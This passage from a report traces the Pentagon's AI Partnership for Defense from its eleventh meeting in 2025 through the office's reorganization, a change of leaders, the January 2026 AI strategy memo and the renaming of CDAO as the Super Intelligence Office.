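According to CDAO, speakers presented use cases from their own countries and discussed mission autonomy and how to put prototypes into practice. Mission autonomy generally means software that lets one or more uncrewed vehicles carry out a task, such as searching an area, without an operator steering each one. It is more directly related to combat than data labeling or contracting, though vehicles can also use the same software to deliver supplies or look for mines. CDAO did not name the systems that delegates discussed or any speaker except Matty.

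The interest in prototypes matched CDAO's own work, as the interest in data quality had in 2023. In December 2024, CDAO held an industry day with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. CDAO said that DIU builds prototypes and CDAO spreads the successful ones across the department, and gave a translation tool as an example.

Matty told the delegates that the AI era in defense had already arrived. He said the open question was "how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically" they would adopt the tools. CDAO named no co-host and did not report whether the delegates met online or in person, although it had hoped after Reston to bring them together again. The partnership still had 16 members, despite Plumb's call to widen it.

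### What changed in the wording

CDAO reuses much of its text from one post to the next. The 2025 post again describes "like-minded" institutions exchanging best practices on subjects that include data readiness and human capital. It also mentions interoperability, as did the posts on the seventh and ninth meetings.

In 2024 CDAO built its whole account of the tenth meeting around the term "Responsible AI". The 2025 post does not use the term, and has only "AI ethics" in the list of subjects and "responsibly" as one of Matty's four adverbs. Responsible AI was the theme of the tenth meeting but not the eleventh, which explains much of the difference. The change of administration is not clearly the cause, since CDAO had also written "AI ethics" in its 2023 list.

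Command and control appeared in both 2024 lists but was gone by 2025. The 2023 post's statement that "the United States cannot succeed alone" was also gone, but CDAO had already left it out in April 2024, under President Biden. The clearest change over the two years is in the themes, which went from preparing data to buying technology, and then to using it.

The best evidence of how a partner saw the forum in this period is Ng's speech of 14 February 2025, less than a month after the new administration took office. He listed the Partnership among the initiatives Singapore supports, ahead of the Political Declaration, so Singapore evidently still considered it worth mentioning. He did not describe anything his ministry had gained from it, and he doubted that countries could reach a global consensus even on civilian AI. He also said Singapore had asked how quickly AI would enter military operations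 rather than whether it would, and Matty told the delegates almost the same thing four months later.

### No twelfth meeting announced

The meetings had become less frequent by then. The dates of the sixth and eighth are unknown, but dividing the time between two meetings with known dates by the number of gaps between them gives the average time between meetings.

| Period | Meetings | Average gap |
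|---|---|---|
| September 2020 to March 2022 | First to fifth | 4.4 months |
| March 2022 to June 2025 | Sixth to eleventh | 6.6 months |
| June 2025 to early December 2026 | None announced | Over 17 months so far |

At the more recent pace, a twelfth meeting would have been due in January 2026 and a thirteenth around the start of August. Neither CDAO nor any partner ministry appears to have announced either meeting. In January 2026, the newest entry in CDAO's list of posts was still about the eleventh meeting. In September, the highlights on CDAO's *Newsroom* page showed its officials at industry conferences and an arms fair and did not mention the Partnership.

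The silence does not prove that the members stopped meeting. CDAO never posted accounts of the sixth and eighth meetings. The sixth took place during a gap of about 17 months between JAIC's announcement of the fifth meeting and CDAO's post on the seventh. The current gap, counted from the post of 13 August 2025, has lasted almost 16 months. CDAO also took seven weeks to report the eleventh meeting and ten to report the seventh, so it might not yet have reported a meeting held in the fall of 2026. It was posting little about other subjects too, and the post on the eleventh meeting was its blog's only entry between late December 2024 and January 2026.

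If the Partnership has not met since June 2025, the current break is the longest in its history, because the sixth meeting fell within a fifteen-month period and the eighth within a ten-month period.

### The office moves down a level

On 14 August 2025, the day after CDAO posted its account of the eleventh meeting, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg moved the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. CDAO's chief had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Feinberg said he wanted to put one official in charge of AI research, engineering and deployment to deliver capabilities faster.

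The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion". It quotes Jack Shanahan, JAIC's first director, who thought that, whatever the intent, "the message to the force is loud and clear: This isn't a priority". DIU had also once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly felt this had limited its influence. Congress later ordered DIU's director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

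The change ended CDAO's direct line to the deputy secretary, but a defense official told the trade outlet MeriTalk that it would not add layers of review. MeriTalk also reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had already left CDAO since the start of the administration.

Andrew Mapes, the acting principal deputy chief, gave a fuller reply in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He acknowledged the concern about "moving AI down" but said the move had made AI more prominent. He said CDAO, for example, no longer had to run its own business office and could concentrate on delivering capabilities to the forces.

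Mapes and Shanahan could both be right, since an office can deliver software faster after handing its paperwork to someone else and still have less influence with the rest of the Pentagon. For the Partnership, rank probably matters more than a shared business office. Norway's defense minister opened the seventh meeting alongside Martell, who was then one step below the deputy secretary. Foreign ministries may be less willing to send a minister to meet someone of lower rank. But Mapes did not discuss the Partnership, and neither did CDAO (2025) in its statement on the move.

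### Stanley and the allies

Matty left after a short tenure, in late 2025, to work on Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley Emerges as Top Candidate for Pentagon CDAO Role*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced Cameron Stanley as Matty's successor on 12 January 2026, in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Names Cameron Stanley Next AI Chief* reports that Stanley had worked at the Pentagon before moving to Amazon Web Services, where he led digital transformation work for national security customers. He was at least the third person to run CDAO since the Reston meeting fifteen months earlier. The twelfth meeting would have been due that January, so the turnover alone might have delayed it.

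In March, Stanley told an industry conference that the department was moving from "strategic enablement" to disciplined delivery. GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026) reports that he found the earlier approach piecemeal. The Partnership, as a forum where officials compare experiences, is almost entirely enablement. It delivers nothing directly to soldiers, and an office that judges its work by what it fielded that month would have trouble showing the Partnership's value.

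Stanley was still talking about allies in September 2026, when he told a cybersecurity conference that America's closest allies lacked the resources, experience and scale to keep up with the US military's adoption of AI, according to AInauten's news summary *US allies lack resources to keep pace on AI*. He said Washington was trying to help them avoid its own mistakes. Culberson had wanted the Partnership to do nearly the same thing, but the summary names only NATO and the Five Eyes as the partners Washington was working with and does not mention the Partnership. The Five Eyes also remained publicly active, with a digital summit in May 2026.

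Those two groups include eleven of the Partnership's fifteen foreign members. Ten are in NATO, now that Finland and Sweden have joined, and Australia is in the Five Eyes. The other four are Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. If the Pentagon let the Partnership lapse and relied on NATO and the Five Eyes, those four would have to depend on bilateral talks like the ones CDAO held in Asia in 2023. One of the original arguments for the Partnership was that it could include countries that share no alliance.

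### The January 2026 strategy

Three days before announcing Stanley's appointment, Hegseth signed a new AI strategy memorandum. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race and concludes that "speed wins". Hegseth ordered CDAO to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law, and listed testing and certification among the areas where the department should remove obstacles.

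Plumb had argued in Reston that speed and responsibility go together. Hegseth accepted a trade-off between them, writing that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A commander facing an enemy who already has a better system might well agree. His memorandum gives no way to tell when a fault is small enough to accept, though, and the ministries in the Partnership had met to compare judgments of this sort.

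The strategy briefly covers Responsible AI under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth barred models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and told CDAO to set benchmarks for objectivity. Because AI vendors often forbid certain uses in their terms, he also gave the department 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts.

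This changes what the term covers. The 2020 principles concerned how the Pentagon should restrain and test its own systems, while much of the new passage concerns restrictions that suppliers place on the Pentagon. Hegseth did not repeal the principles, but he told CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. At a 2026 meeting on Responsible AI, an American delegate might therefore want to discuss contract terms, and a Norwegian delegate testing and human control.

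According to the memorandum's only sentence on allies, the department would "leverage the access, capabilities, investments, and insights of America's allies and partners" in support of shared objectives. The sentence describes what the United States can obtain from its allies, and mentions neither the Partnership nor any exchange of experience with them. It does cite the international part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which could easily justify another meeting of the Partnership. None of the seven projects that Hegseth told CDAO to prioritize, which range from drone swarms to AI agents for office work, is for working with other countries.

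Nine months later, GAO found that CDAO had supported Responsible AI since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing. The department's 2022 plan had divided the work into 64 tasks spread across many Pentagon organizations, so progress depended on those organizations talking to one another. CDAO had a forum for that purpose. GAO recommended that CDAO define the forum's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and address its own workforce needs.

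That forum is internal and separate from the Partnership, but CDAO has never published a meeting schedule for the Partnership either. If CDAO had not settled how often its own colleagues should meet to discuss Responsible AI, irregular meetings with foreign ministries are less surprising and do not necessarily mean that anyone decided to abandon the allies.

### The renaming

The Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) on 13 November 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on 29 September telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), so the new name did not mean that the Pentagon had built anything more powerful.

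The Pentagon promised that existing programs, industry solicitations and "defense partnerships will continue uninterrupted", according to the text carried by Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). It did not name the AI Partnership for Defense. The promise may well cover it, but the announcement is mostly about programs and suppliers, and "defense partnerships" could equally mean work with companies or individual allies. The promise would also mean little if the Partnership had already stopped meeting. The order might make a future meeting harder to find, since American officials would now have a reason to avoid the words "AI Partnership" in an announcement.

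Before the renaming, CDAO's *Organization* page carried a history of the office from 2021 to 2026. It listed an internal governance council and the takeover of a computer network, but no meeting of the Partnership. The forum was founded in 2020, too early for the page, but its first in-person meeting, in 2024, fell within the period covered. CDAO had also left the Partnership out of its first-year review in 2023, so this neglect began before the current administration.

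Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported on 24 November that the leadership page on the redesigned website had been cut to two people, Stanley and Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven, the department's best-known AI program, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were empty. A former military official told Vincent that "transparency is a must" because AI is now so involved in military operations.

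In June 2026, a few months before the renaming, the earlier version of CDAO's site still listed a deputy chief for policy, Kaleb Redden, whose predecessor John Turner had spoken for the Partnership in 2023. According to his CDAO biography, Redden had been the US deputy coordinator for AUKUS, the security pact with Australia and Britain, so he had experience of cooperating with allies and could presumably have organized another meeting. The new leadership page does not show whether he is still there or who is responsible for the Partnership now.
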